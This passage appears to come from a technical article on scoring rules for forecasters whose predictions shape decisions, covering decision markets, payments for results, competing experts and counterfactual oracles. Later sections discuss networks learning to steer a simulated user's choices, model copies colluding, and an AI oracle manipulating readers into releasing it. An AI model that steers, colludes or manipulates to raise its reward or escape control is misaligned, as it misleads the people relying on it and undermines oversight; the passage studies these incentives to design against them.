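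Wang and Pfeiffer's shares correct this. A share in B pays $1/0.95 if the organizer flips the coin and it lands heads, with no refund otherwise. Its expected value is 0.59 × 0.95 × $1/0.95 = 59 cents. A share in A is worth 60 cents by the same reasoning, so the market ranks the coins correctly even before anyone learns the nature of B. The weights remove the link between the information and the choice, as they do when statisticians analyse a trial in which some patients had a higher chance of treatment than others.

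This works only if the random draw settles the choice. If the chair can overrule the draw after learning something new, traders must again guess what a firing would reveal about the chair. The theorems also assume that forecasts don't change the effect of each action. If employees resign after reading that traders expect a project to fail, a low forecast helps cause the failure, and weighting by the probability of the action doesn't remove that influence.

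Hanson's remedies don't require deliberately taking worse actions, but they address only the bias that comes from late information. In the solar and wind example, no information arrives between the last trade and the decision, yet the trader under MAX still profits by calling wind hopeless. Careful timing does not test her forecast for wind.

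## Paying the forecaster for results and asking for less

Weighted scores work only if the decision maker sometimes takes an action that looks worse, and a company may not be willing to do that. If it always takes the best-looking action, it can't ensure that the expert's forecasts are honest for every action. It can still ensure that it chooses the right action and gets an honest forecast for that action if it pays the expert partly for how well things turn out.

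### A bonus for success

Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric score is the simplest payment of this kind. The decision maker again takes the action with the highest reported chance of success. If p is that chance, a single expert receives

success: 1 − (1 − p)²

failure: −p²

Apart from the 1, this is ordinary scoring by squared error, which costs the expert (1 − p)² after a success and p² after a failure. The 1 is a bonus for success, whatever the forecast was. If the expert believes that the action has a chance q of succeeding, the expected payment is

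q[1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)²

The expert therefore does best by reporting p = q for the chosen action, and an honest expert expects a score of q². Since q² increases with q, the expert wants the decision maker to take the action most likely to succeed. Under squared error alone, an honest expert expects a score of −q(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 1/2, so the expert prefers an action with a predictable outcome.

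Suppose a drug works half the time and surgery works 5 per cent of the time. The table gives the expert's expected payment for several reports.

| Report for the drug | Report for surgery | Treatment | Squared error only | With a bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.05 (honest) | Drug | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.04 | 0.05 (honest) | Surgery | −0.0475 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.6 | Surgery | −0.35 | −0.30 |
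| 0.9 | 0.1 | Drug | −0.41 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 (honest) | 0 | Drug | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Understating the drug's chance of success benefits the expert without the bonus, but with it the same lie reduces the expected payment from 0.25 to 0.0025. The report (0.9, 0.1) also earns less than the truth, whereas an expert who received a flat payment for each recovery could make that report without losing anything. The decision maker gives up the incentive for an accurate report on surgery, since the last row shows that the expert can call surgery hopeless without reducing the expected payment.

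The bonus must be at least 1. With a bonus of b, an honest expert expects a payment of q² + (b − 1)q from an action with chance q of success. The slope at q = 0 is b − 1, so if b is below 1, the expected payment falls before it rises. With a bonus of 0.9, for example, an action with a 0.05 chance of success has an expected payment of −0.0025, while an action that is certain to fail has an expected payment of 0. An expert choosing between the two would steer the decision maker to the one that is certain to fail.

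A larger bonus also works and gives the expert more reason to distinguish between poor actions. If two actions have success probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, the better one is worth only 0.0003 more to the expert with a bonus of 1, but 0.0103 more with a bonus of 2. With the larger bonus, the decision maker pays an extra 1 after every success.

### Asking for a recommendation

The forecasts for rejected actions carry no guarantee, so the decision maker may as well not ask for them. Chen and colleagues consider an expert who recommends one action and forecasts only its outcome. The decision maker takes that action and scores the forecast. In their solar and wind example, the company could offer the expert a percentage of the profit, and the expert would then recommend the more profitable investment.

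They call a score a *recommendation rule* if it always leads the expert to recommend what the decision maker would choose with the expert's information. Whether one exists depends on how the decision maker ranks probability distributions over outcomes. Chen and colleagues prove that a recommendation rule exists exactly when some convex function G gives a higher number to every distribution that the decision maker prefers. (G must also be *subdifferentiable*, meaning that it has a tangent at every point, including the edges.)

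The rule is constructed by putting G into the standard formula that turns a convex function into a proper score. An expert who forecasts honestly then expects a score of G(p), so the expert recommends the action whose distribution has the highest G. The expert and the decision maker agree on the best action because G measures how much the decision maker likes the distribution, whereas under the symmetric scores that cause trouble it measures how predictable the outcome is. The expert doesn't need to know the decision maker's preferences, because they are already built into the score.

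Othman and Sandholm's payment comes from the curve G(p) = p², where p is the chance of success. Its slope is 2p, so the formula gives p² + 2p(1 − p) = 1 − (1 − p)² after a success and p² − 2p² = −p² after a failure.

The proof that G must be convex uses the fact that, under any score, the expert's best attainable expected score is a convex function of the distribution. If no convex function matches the decision maker's preferences, the expert's score must rank some pair of distributions wrongly or tie them. An expert who believes that one action leads to the worse distribution and every other action leads to the better one can then recommend the wrong action without lowering their expected score.

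Most decision makers meet this condition. Anyone who maximizes an expected value does, because expected value is linear in the probabilities and linear functions are convex. This includes people who dislike financial risk, if they maximize the expected value of some measure of satisfaction.

The condition excludes anyone who strictly prefers a random mixture of options to each option alone. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two equally sick patients, and it would rather toss a coin than choose between them. A convex function can't be higher at a mixture than at both of the two options being mixed. So under any score, the expert can't expect to score higher by recommending the toss than by recommending whichever direct choice scores better, and the hospital can't rely on the expert to recommend the toss.

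If G is strictly convex, the expert also does strictly best by reporting the full distribution for the recommended action. Chen and colleagues left open which other preferences might allow this.

### Why only the expected value comes with the recommendation

If an action can only succeed or fail, its chance of success describes its possible results completely. But a project might earn any of several profits, and the company may want to know the whole probability distribution over them, for instance to judge the risk of bankruptcy. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask how much of that distribution a company can elicit from an expert if it always follows the expert's recommendation and wants the highest expected utility. *Utility* is a number for how good a result is, such as the profit.

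They first show why Brier's quadratic score shouldn't be applied to the forecast for the recommended action. Suppose one project is equally likely to earn 0, 1, 2 or 3 million, and another is certain to earn nothing. An honest forecast has an expected score of 1/4 for the first project and 1 for the second. To maximize the expected score, the expert recommends the project that is certain to earn nothing.

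A cleverer scoring rule doesn't avoid the problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer call a *decision scoring rule* proper if the expert can't do better than to recommend the best action and forecast its outcome honestly. They prove that a proper rule can strictly reward the expert only for the right recommendation and the right expected utility for it. A choice between two projects illustrates the proof's two steps. The safe project is certain to earn 5 million, and the risky one is equally likely to earn 0 or 10 million.

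- Both projects have an expected profit of 5 million, so an honest forecast of either must have the same expected score. Suppose the safe project scored higher by some margin. A slightly better version of the risky project, with an expected profit of 5.1 million, would still score lower than the safe one, because expected scores change gradually. The expert would then recommend the worse project.
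- Call this common score V. Now consider the forecast that the profit will be 0, 5 or 10 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. It is an even mixture of the two projects and also has a mean of 5 million, so it has an expected score of V when it is true. This V is the average of what the same forecast would score if the project were in fact the safe one and if it were in fact the risky one. Neither of these can exceed V, because the honest forecast scores V in both cases and the rule is proper. Both must therefore equal V.

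So an expert who is sure of a profit of 5 million loses nothing by reporting a spread from 0 to 10 million. Any payment for getting the spread right would make the expert prefer some projects to equally good ones, and therefore also to slightly better ones. The theorem leaves out extreme cases, such as a forecast that rules out a result the expert thinks possible. For the same reason that the payment can't reward an accurate spread, it can depend on the profit but not on how the company earned it.

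Othman and Sandholm's payment elicits the full distribution for the chosen action, but this doesn't make it an exception, because with only two outcomes the expected value determines the distribution.

### Why the payment must be a straight line in the profit

Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that, for any given report, a proper payment must be *affine* in the resulting utility, meaning that a graph of the payment against the profit is a straight line. The slope of that line can't be negative.

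Paying the expert a nonlinear function of profit changes the expert's attitude to risk. If the company paid the square of the profit in millions, a safe project earning 6 million would pay the expert 36 units, while an even chance of 0 or 10 million would pay 50 on average, despite its lower expected profit of 5 million. A fee that rises with profits but ignores losses can also make a riskier project pay the expert more when its expected profit is lower. If the expert receives 10 per cent of any profit and owes nothing after a loss, a certain profit of 2 million pays the expert 0.2 million, while a coin toss between gaining and losing 10 million pays 0.5 million on average, although its expected profit before the fee is zero.

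Once the payment is a straight line in the profit, the general theorem of Frongillo and Kash supplies the rest. With m for the reported expected profit and y for the actual profit, every proper payment has the form

payment = F(m) + F′(m)(y − m)

where F is a convex function that never decreases and F′(m) is its slope at m. This is the diagram of tangents again, with expected profit along the horizontal axis in place of probability. If the slope is always above zero, the expert has a strict reason to recommend the best project. If F is strictly convex, the expert also has a strict reason to report its expected profit correctly.

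### Selling the expert shares at rising prices

The slope F′(m) is the number of shares in the project that the expert ends up holding, and the rest of the formula is their price. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every proper decision scoring rule amounts to giving or selling shares to the expert at prices that don't depend on the recommended action.

Their simplest rule that reveals the expected profit uses F(m) = m²/2, which gives

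payment = my − m²/2

Suppose each share pays $1,000 per $1 million of profit. The company sells shares, or fractions of shares, to the expert at a price per share that starts near zero and rises steadily, reaching $1,000 after she has bought one share, $2,000 after two, and so on. An expert who expects a profit of $6 million values each share at $6,000, so she buys until the price reaches $6,000 and ends up with six shares. The company can therefore infer her expectation from the number of shares she buys.

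In the table, the expected profit is 6 million for project A and 4 million for project B. The last three columns are in thousands of dollars.

| Recommendation | Reported expected profit (millions) | Price of her shares | Expected payout | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 (honest) | 18 | 36 | 18 |
| A | 4 | 8 | 24 | 16 |
| A | 8 | 32 | 48 | 16 |
| B | 4 (honest) | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 18 | 24 | 6 |

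A forecaster that understates the profit misses shares that cost less than they are worth, and one that overstates it pays too much for the last few. Recommending B makes every share worth less.

Doubling this payment gives 2my − m². If y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and m is the reported chance p, this equals 2p − p², or 1 − (1 − p)², after a success and −p² after a failure. Othman and Sandholm's payment is therefore twice this one.

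Counting shares also shows why the bonus had to be at least 1. Squared error alone pays the expert (2p − 1)y − p², which amounts to holding 2p − 1 shares in success. This number is negative when the forecast p is below one half, so the expert gains if the action fails. A bonus of 1 adds one share, raising the holding to 2p, which is never negative.

The same problem returns if every project loses money. With expected profits of −2 and −4 million, the formula my − m²/2 gives the expert a negative number of shares. Her expected payment for an honest report is 2 for the first project and 8 for the second, so she recommends the one with the bigger loss. The company can correct this by giving her five shares at the start. Her expected payments are then −8 and −12, so she prefers the smaller loss, and she holds a positive number of shares for any expected loss below 5 million.

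A company that wants only a recommendation can give the expert a fixed number of shares and sell her none. She then has a strict incentive to recommend the best project, but no incentive to forecast its profit honestly. If the company also offers her one extra share for $5,000, whether she buys it shows whether she expects a profit above $5 million, just as one household's decision shows whether the chance of a flood is above its threshold. To learn the exact profit she expects, the company must offer shares at a continuous range of prices.

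The prices must be the same for every project. The expert then can't profit by steering the decision maker to the action with the most inaccurate price, as a trader can in Hanson's decision markets.

### Several experts and the ban on short-selling

Othman and Sandholm's bonus works only for a single expert. Chen and colleagues also designed their recommendation rules only for a single expert, and called extending them to several an open challenge. Oesterheld and Conitzer show what form any solution must take.

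In their model, each expert has some private information, and the company takes the best action given everything the experts report. Honest reporting is a *Nash equilibrium* if no expert can gain by lying when all the others are honest. Suppose that, whatever the others report, an expert might still know something that would change the company's mind in any direction. Then, for honest reporting to be an equilibrium, that expert's payment must itself be a proper decision scoring rule. In one scheme that works, each expert reports what they know and recommends an action for every combination of facts that the others might report. The company looks up the recommendations that match the reported facts, follows the majority, and pays each expert in shares.

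Therefore, no expert may profit when the project goes badly. The company has to ban *short-selling*, which means betting that a share will lose value. The trader who called wind energy hopeless held such a bet, because she gained if the company invested in solar and made a loss. An expert can still express bad news about solar under Oesterheld and Conitzer's rules by recommending wind or buying fewer shares.

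Unlike a prediction market, these rules can't pay experts according to how much their information improves the forecast. Suppose a company plans to choose project A, which it expects to earn 6 million. An engineer might find that A will earn only 2 million and project B will earn 6 million, or that A will earn 6 million as expected. The first finding would save the company 4 million and the second would change nothing. Yet both lead to an expected profit of 6 million, so an honest report must have the same expected payment in either case.

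Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest fixing each expert's number of shares in advance, in proportion to what the company would pay for that expert's information before seeing it. An engineer whose tests often reveal a bad project would then get more shares than one whose tests never do.

A company can sometimes elicit a full distribution by dividing the work between experts. In one example, the first expert sometimes knows which action is best, and the company follows any recommendation that expert makes. It pays the first expert in proportion to the result and pays a second expert by the Brier score for forecasting the outcome of the recommended action. The second expert can't affect the choice when the first has made a recommendation, so the ordinary theory of scoring applies again. If the first expert has no recommendation, the second must make one, and the company has to pay for it with shares.

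### How large a share the expert needs

An expert who already has the information and no other interests will recommend the best action for any share, however small. An expert who must first do costly research needs a larger share. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* considers a company that doesn't know what research is possible or what it would cost.

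Suppose the expert can do research, at her own expense, that would raise the company's expected profit from zero to 10 million. If she gets 30 per cent of the profit, she won't do research that costs 3.1 million, and the company misses a net gain of 6.9 million. If she gets 70 per cent, the company pays her 7 million even when the research costs almost nothing. A share of one half limits the shortfall to 5 million, whatever the research costs. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no other contract has a better worst case. With n experts, the best contract gives each of them 1/(n + 1) of the profit, so four experts would get a fifth each and the company would keep a fifth. Choosing actions at random doesn't improve the worst case.

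These shares are large because they are meant for a company that knows nothing about what the research costs. A company that knows the research is cheap compared with its value can offer much less.

Paying an expert for accurately reporting expected profit can also distort her choice of research. Suppose she expects project A to earn 6 million and can do one of two studies. A market study would reveal whether A will earn 2 million or 10 million, which are equally likely, but A is the best project either way. A product test would lead to a better choice of project and raise the expected profit to 7 million. Under the rule my − m²/2, an expert who reports honestly expects (2² + 10²)/4 = 26 after the market study and 7²/2 = 24.5 after the product test, so she prefers the study that can't change the decision. If she received a fixed share of the profit, she would expect a share of 6 million after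 the market study and the same share of 7 million after the product test, so she would choose the test. Oesterheld and Conitzer report that fixed shares are the only contracts that secure an honest recommendation without ever making irrelevant research more attractive than relevant research.

### Results that are hard to measure

Paying a forecaster for results requires a measure of how good the outcome was, whereas scoring its accuracy requires only a record of what happened. Suppose a hospital pays an expert according to how many patients survive for 30 days, although patients care more about surviving for five years. If 90 per cent of patients survive for 30 days with a drug and 80 per cent with surgery, the expert recommends the drug, even if more patients would survive for five years with surgery.

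The decision maker only has to value the result that occurs, after it occurs, rather than every possible result in advance. Random measurement errors do no harm on average, because the payment is linear in the result and the errors cancel out. But errors that favour one action can change the expert's recommendation. If the accounts overstate the profit of project B by 3 million, its expected profit appears to be 7 million instead of 4 million, and the expert recommends it over A.

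The weighted scores of Chen and colleagues have an advantage when the decision maker can observe results but has no reliable way to value them. The scores test the forecasts without a measure of value, and the decision maker can use its own judgment to weigh the forecasts against each other.

### False forecasts for the options not taken

An expert who receives shares can describe the rejected options however she likes, as long as the best one still looks best. If the best option becomes unavailable, her forecasts can't be relied on to choose among the rest.

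If the doctor runs out of the drug, he can ask again about the remaining treatments. If he won't have time to ask again, he can ask for a plan in advance. Oesterheld and Conitzer's general model allows the decision maker to learn something after the expert has reported, such as the result of a blood test or a shortage at the pharmacy. The expert recommends an action for each possible finding and receives shares that pay out under each one. This gives her a strict incentive to recommend the best action for every finding she thinks possible. The doctor can also ask her how likely each finding is and score her answer with an ordinary proper scoring rule, because her recommendation doesn't affect the blood test.

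Uncertainty about the decision maker's preferences also gives the expert more reason to report honestly. Suppose a drug works half the time, surgery works a quarter of the time, and the patient would give up some chance of recovery, c, to avoid the drug's side effects. The expert thinks c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and she receives one share in the patient's result, counting the side effects. If she reports honestly, the patient chooses surgery when c is above 0.25. If she reports 0.01 for surgery, the patient takes the drug for any c up to 0.49, which is a mistake when c is between 0.25 and 0.49. The lie lowers her expected payment by 0.24²/2, or about 0.03. Lying about the treatment less likely to work can therefore still reduce her payment, because it changes the patient's choice for some values of c.

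### An expert with a stake in the result

Paying for results gives the expert a financial stake in whatever the decision maker measures. An expert with six shares gains $6,000 for each extra million of reported profit, whether the profit is real or an accountant falsified it. Chen and colleagues assume that the expert can influence the result only through the recommendation. They mention that Shi and co-authors, in 2009, designed scores for forecasters who can also act on the world, rewarding them only for helpful actions. Such scores still depend on an honest record of the result.

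A model trained on this payment would learn to recommend whatever raises the measured result, much like the hospital's model that engineers trained only on recovery. But this payment also rewards the model for accurately reporting the expected value of the action it recommends, so that number at least would be informative to a patient.

The expert's other interests can still outweigh the shares. Suppose the expert in the table would privately gain $12,000 if the company chose project B. Recommending B would then bring her $8,000 + $12,000 = $20,000, compared with $18,000 for A. Doubling all the payments would restore her incentive to be honest, since A would bring her $36,000 and B only $28,000. If the company knew about the $12,000, it could instead deduct that amount from her payment for recommending B, as Boutilier proposed for experts with a private stake.

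Paying only for accuracy doesn't produce a neutral expert either. An expert who can influence a project and receives a symmetric score gains as much from ensuring that it fails as from ensuring that it succeeds. Under Othman and Sandholm's payment, the expert's expected reward is q², so sabotage always reduces it.

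## Setting forecasters against each other

Paying an expert for results requires someone to value each result and gives the expert a stake in that valuation. Paying for accuracy avoids both problems but rewards the expert for steering the decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes removing this reward by adding a second expert. Each expert forecasts the result of every action, and the decision maker takes the action it prefers. Each expert then receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of its rivals.

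### Why a predictable outcome stops paying

Hudson (2025), in the conference version of *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of an intensive care unit. Patients of a certain type have a 90 per cent chance of dying with ordinary care and a 20 per cent chance with extra care. Under the quadratic score, a lone expert who forecasts honestly expects a score of 0.82 if the unit gives ordinary care and 0.68 if it gives extra care. The expert therefore gains by claiming that extra care is deadlier than ordinary care, so that the unit withholds it.

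Now suppose two experts both know the true figures. Under the quadratic score, each one's expected payment is

2 × [(rival's error)² − (own error)²]

where an error is the gap between the forecast and the true probability for the action taken. The part of the score that depends on how predictable the action is appears in both experts' scores and cancels. If the unit switches to ordinary care, each expert's score rises by 0.14, and so does the amount subtracted from it.

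The table compares an expert who works alone with one who faces an honest rival. When the two experts disagree, the unit believes the more favourable forecast for each kind of care.

| Forecast deaths, extra care | Forecast deaths, ordinary care | Alone: care given, expected score | With rival: care given, expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (honest) | 90% (honest) | Extra, 0.68 | Extra, 0 |
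| 95% | 90% (honest) | Ordinary, 0.82 | Extra, −1.125 |
| 20% (honest) | 10% | Ordinary, −0.46 | Ordinary, −1.28 |
| 20% (honest) | 50% | Extra, 0.68 | Extra, 0 |

A lone expert benefits from the lie in the second row. When the expert faces an honest rival, the lie doesn't change the decision, and the expert loses because its forecast is wrong about the care that patients receive.

### What Hudson proves

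The table covers only the case of an honest rival, but both experts might lie. Hudson proves that in every Nash equilibrium the decision maker takes the action it would prefer if it knew the truth, and every expert forecasts that action correctly. The proof has three steps.

- No forecast has a better expected score than the truth, so an honest expert never expects less than zero. All the payments add up to zero, so in equilibrium every expert must expect exactly zero.
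- Suppose both experts claim that ordinary care kills only 10 per cent of patients. The unit gives ordinary care and both experts expect zero. If one of them corrects the figure to 90 per cent, the unit still believes the other, and the honest expert expects to earn 1.28. The shared exaggeration is therefore not an equilibrium.
- Suppose both claim that extra care kills 95 per cent. If one corrects this to 20 per cent, the unit gives extra care and the honest expert expects to earn 1.125. Talking down the best action is not an equilibrium either.

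The payment gives forecasters a strict incentive to report the whole distribution of results for the chosen action accurately. For an expert paid in shares, the strict incentive covers only the expected value.

Forecasts for rejected actions can still be wrong, as the last row of the table shows, but the size of the error is limited. Suppose a drug works 50 per cent of the time and surgery 40 per cent. If one expert reports 0.2 for surgery, the other can report 0.51, get surgery chosen, and win, because 0.51 is closer to 0.4 than 0.2 is. In equilibrium no forecast for surgery can be below 0.3. The limit is looser for actions that are much worse than the best one.

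The decision maker only has to rank distributions of outcomes. Even the hospital that would rather toss a coin for its one kidney qualifies, though no score for a single expert could serve it. Hudson proves that, among symmetric payments, only a strictly proper score minus the rivals' average score, plus any amount that depends only on the rivals' reports, can secure these results for every ranking. A developer is therefore unlikely to arrive at such incentives by accident.

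### How the decision maker handles disagreement

A decision maker who believes the more favourable forecast ignores half of what the experts report, and might not stick to this rule when the experts disagree. Averaging the forecasts also works with two experts, if the decision maker's preferences satisfy a standard condition that holds for anyone who maximizes an expected value.

Averaging the reports can fail with three experts. Suppose the drug works 60 per cent of the time and surgery 55 per cent, but all three experts report 0 for the drug and an honest 0.55 for surgery. Even if one of them switches to the most extreme report possible, 1 for the drug and 0 for surgery, the averages are 0.33 and 0.37, so the doctor still operates. No expert can gain by changing its report alone, so the false reports are an equilibrium. Hudson shows that this equilibrium disappears if experts can change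 their reports together, or if the decision maker occasionally leaves a randomly chosen expert out of the average.

A decision maker that also wants honest forecasts for rejected actions could take an action on which the experts disagree whenever there is one, and otherwise take the action that looks best. In theory this makes honesty strictly best for every action, but in practice tiny errors would create disagreements about every action, and the choice would not depend on what the decision maker wants.

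Random choice is more robust, and it worsens decisions less here than with a single expert. The weighted scores of Chen and colleagues require the decision maker to take every action with some probability, including terrible ones. Hudson proves that with competing experts, the decision maker can choose randomly among only the actions it would accept if it knew the truth. In equilibrium, the experts forecast honestly for all of those actions. The decision rule must meet some mild conditions, such as never ruling out an action because it looks better.

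When an action is described vaguely, a forecast can influence how it is carried out. For example, a forecast for "surgery" may affect which operation the surgeon performs. A decision maker can describe its options in fine detail without asking the forecasters about each one. It splits the options into two halves, asks what would follow from choosing within each half, keeps the better half and repeats, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand options.

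### Why a market with the same payment fails

Traders in Hanson's decision markets also receive a difference between two scores, yet Othman and Sandholm proved that some trader can always gain by exaggerating. A trader sees the earlier forecast before making her own. If it contains errors, she can steer the decision towards the option whose error she wants to be paid for correcting. The opening forecast may come from the market's organizer, who isn't competing for accuracy and pays for the errors in that forecast.

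In the solar and wind example, the trader gained by calling wind hopeless only because the market's forecast for solar was wrong. Now suppose she faces a rival who reports at the same time and shares her beliefs of 1/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The rival has made no error for her to correct. If she calls wind hopeless, the company believes the rival's 2/5 and invests in wind, and she expects to lose 0.32.

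Neither expert can now see the other's mistakes before reporting, and the two are now equally well informed. Hudson's proof relies heavily on the second change.

### Loans decided by reports that nobody else sees

In lending, simultaneous reports can help even when people's beliefs differ. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment*, York, Dahleh and Parkes (2021) consider a lender whose borrowers have little credit history. Several people who know the borrowers report the probability that each borrower will repay. The lender averages the reports and lends if the average is above a threshold. It never chooses at random, and it learns nothing about borrowers it turns down.

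A recommender who can't see the other reports doesn't know who will get a loan, so a strictly proper payment may be possible here even though Chen and colleagues' theorem seems to rule it out. Any report she makes might be tested if there is some chance that the other reports are favourable enough for the loan to go ahead even when she reports zero. York and colleagues call this condition a "grain of no veto". When it holds, her uncertainty about the other reports serves the same purpose as the random draw.

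The payment also has to remove her motive to influence the loan. Let t be the lowest report from her that would secure the loan, given everyone else's. If she reports p and the lender makes the loan, she receives

repaid: ln(p/t) / ln(1/t)

default: ln[(1 − p)/(1 − t)] / ln(1/t)

She receives nothing if there is no loan. An honest recommender expects a positive payment whenever her belief is above t, which is also when her honest report secures the loan. She therefore has no reason to push through a loan she thinks too risky or to block one she thinks safe enough. If beliefs can take any value between 0 and 1, honesty is strictly best as long as each recommender's weight in the average is below 1 minus the threshold. With equal weights and a threshold of 0.6, the lender needs at least three recommenders.

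The payment fails if the lender can't fund every good borrower. York and colleagues give an example with a threshold of 0.5 and money for one loan.

| | Recommender 1 | Recommender 2 | Recommender 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about borrower 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Belief about borrower 2 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

If everyone is honest, borrower 1 gets the loan and recommender 2 expects a payment of 0.07. If she reports 0 for borrower 1, borrower 2 gets the loan and she expects 0.17.

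The remedy is adapted from auction theory. Each recommender receives her weight, here one third, if the borrower repays. She also pays an immediate charge equal to the value that everyone else loses because of her report, where keeping the money counts as an option worth 0.5. Recommender 2 expects 0.133 − 0.067 = 0.067 if she reports honestly and 0.283 − 0.233 = 0.050 if she lies. The difference is the gap between the two borrowers' averages, so she now wants the loan to go to the borrower with the higher average.

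These guarantees assume that a recommender's belief about a borrower wouldn't change if she learned what the others had reported. They may also give her only a weak reason to be honest. If a borrower has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a loan, the expected penalty for a false report about that borrower is a thousandth of what it would be if the loan were certain. By 2021, York and colleagues had begun a trial with 100 agricultural borrowers in Uganda.

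### Training a network against itself

Hudson tested the competitive reward on small neural networks in an artificial problem with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A separate, randomly generated network set the true probabilities. A simulated user with random preferences chose among the actions, favouring those with better predicted outcomes. The networks trained on the logarithmic score, and the training algorithm accounted for how each forecast changed the user's choice, so a network could raise its score by steering that choice.

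The first experiment compared ordinary training with two kinds of competition. In one, the network competed against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. In the other, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to get two slightly different forecasts and trained each against the other.

Ordinary training produced the most accurate forecasts for the actions the user took, because the network steered the user towards predictable actions. The network's accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. Under both kinds of competition, accuracy across all actions and the user's results kept improving. Both differences from ordinary training were statistically significant.

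The second experiment began with networks that had already learned to steer the user's choice. Competition with an identical copy corrected them about as well as training that ignored the effect on that choice. This is expected, because identical forecasts have a difference of zero whichever action the user takes, so training doesn't reward a network for changing the action. Competition between slightly different forecasts corrected the networks faster and led to better accuracy and better results for the user. It differed significantly from training that ignored the choice, but not from competition with an identical copy.

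The pattern held under several changes, including averaging the forecasts, using the Brier score and adding more competitors. But the simulated user had some chance of choosing any action, or in one variant any action with above-median expected value. The experiments therefore don't directly test the theorem about a decision maker that always takes the action that looks best.

### One expert for the choice and one for the forecast

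Caspar Oesterheld has objected that two experts could simply divide the work, as in his example with Conitzer. One recommends an action and receives a share of the result, while the other forecasts that result and is rewarded with a strictly proper score. The decision maker again gets the right action and a full, honest forecast for it, and the two experts don't need to know the same things.

Hudson objects to paying for results in general because the decision maker must specify its utility function, which is often hard. Such payment can also fail if the outcome changes the decision maker's values or its ability to report them. Oesterheld answers that the decision maker only has to value the one result that occurs, whereas Hudson's scheme requires it to compare whole distributions of possible results before it acts.

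Oesterheld's arrangement looks safer when results are easy to value, as with profits or repaid loans, because it works even when the forecasters have unequal knowledge. Hudson's scheme has the advantage when the decision maker can rank forecasts but can't reliably value a result, or doesn't simply maximize an expected value.

### Collusion, copies and unequal knowledge

Experts who collude can't extract money from the decision maker, because the payments always add up to zero. They also can't profit at the expense of an honest expert, who never expects to lose money. But someone with an outside interest can bribe them. If a surgeon bribes both experts to call the drug hopeless, each scores zero, as if both had been honest, so even a small bribe is enough. The only obstacle is that either expert could earn more by betraying the other, and experts who work together repeatedly may learn not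 to betray each other.

Two copies of one model have nearly equal knowledge, which suits the theorem, but they may also coordinate without communicating. The proof concerns whether an expert can gain by changing its report while its rival's stays fixed. A model that expects its copy to match its report would expect a payment of zero for every forecast, so it would have no reason to prefer the true one. Hudson's training method avoids this by holding the copy fixed at each step, but this doesn't show how a more capable model would reason about its copy after training.

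When one expert knows more than the other, that expert can again gain by misreporting to steer the decision. Suppose one expert knows that the drug works half the time and surgery 40 per cent of the time, while the other is right about the drug but thinks surgery works 10 per cent of the time. If the first expert reports 0.51 for surgery, the doctor operates, and the expert expects to earn 2 × (0.3² − 0.11²) = 0.16 instead of the zero expected from an honest report. The patient's chance of recovery falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

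When the doctor averages the forecasts, a rival who knows nothing does not deter an informed expert from misreporting. Suppose one treatment works 90 per cent of the time and a second works 2 per cent of the time, and the rival reports 0.5 for both. The rival's quadratic score is always 0.5, so subtracting it leaves the expert preferring the second treatment just as much as if there were no rival. By reporting 0 for the first and 0.02 for the second, the expert brings the averages to 0.25 and 0.26, and the doctor chooses the second.

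Hudson lists unequal information as an open problem and cites the experiment with slightly different forecasts as evidence that disagreement need not lead to dishonesty. Those differences came from randomly switching off parts of one network, so neither forecaster had a lasting advantage on any particular action. A forecaster with such an advantage would know which action to steer the decision maker toward.

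## Scoring only forecasts that nobody acted on

Competition between forecasters still rewards steering the decision when one of them knows more than its rivals. Competition, random choice and payment for results all score forecasts that someone may have read and acted on. Another remedy is to hide some forecasts from everyone and score only those. A forecast that nobody reads can't change anyone's decision, so the forecaster can't influence the outcomes that determine its score.

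Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed this for an *oracle*, an AI system that can only answer questions. They worried that a capable oracle could manipulate its readers through its answers, for instance into giving it more control. As a worst case, they assumed that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximizes its reward would then always give such an answer.

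### The counterfactual oracle

The first of their two designs, the *counterfactual oracle*, works as follows.

- People ask a question that a machine can check later, such as whether a bank will fail within a month.
- The oracle answers, and a random draw determines whether to hide the answer.
- If the draw doesn't hide the answer, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read what it reported.
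- If the draw hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system records it, waits for the outcome and pays the oracle by a strictly proper score.

Let e be the probability of hiding the answer, and let q₀ be the chance that the bank fails if nobody reads a forecast. An oracle that reports p has an expected reward of

e × [q₀ S(p, yes) + (1 − q₀) S(p, no)] + (1 − e) × 0

The report can't affect q₀, because nobody has read it in the cases that count toward the score. It can't affect e either, because the draw doesn't depend on the report. The bracket is therefore the ordinary expected score of a forecaster whose belief is q₀, and the oracle does best by reporting q₀. A report that would persuade people to release the oracle gains it nothing, because they read the report only after the oracle has received a score of zero.

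The argument also applies to questions about quantities, such as a share price, and one hiding event can cover many questions if the system adds up their scores. The oracle can also name the most likely of several outcomes and give its probability. Armstrong and O'Rourke score this answer using a convex curve that rises throughout, like the one behind Othman and Sandholm's bonus for success. A symmetric score could reward the oracle for naming an outcome that is almost certain not to happen.

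### A forecast that could start a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes an oracle's forecast of whether a bank will fail. The bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing if nobody reads a forecast, and a published forecast of 10 per cent or less leaves that chance unchanged. A forecast of 60 per cent frightens depositors into withdrawing their money, which raises the chance to 90 per cent. A forecast of 90 per cent or more raises it to 97 per cent. Between these points the chance rises steadily. The table gives the oracle's expected quadratic score under two arrangements.

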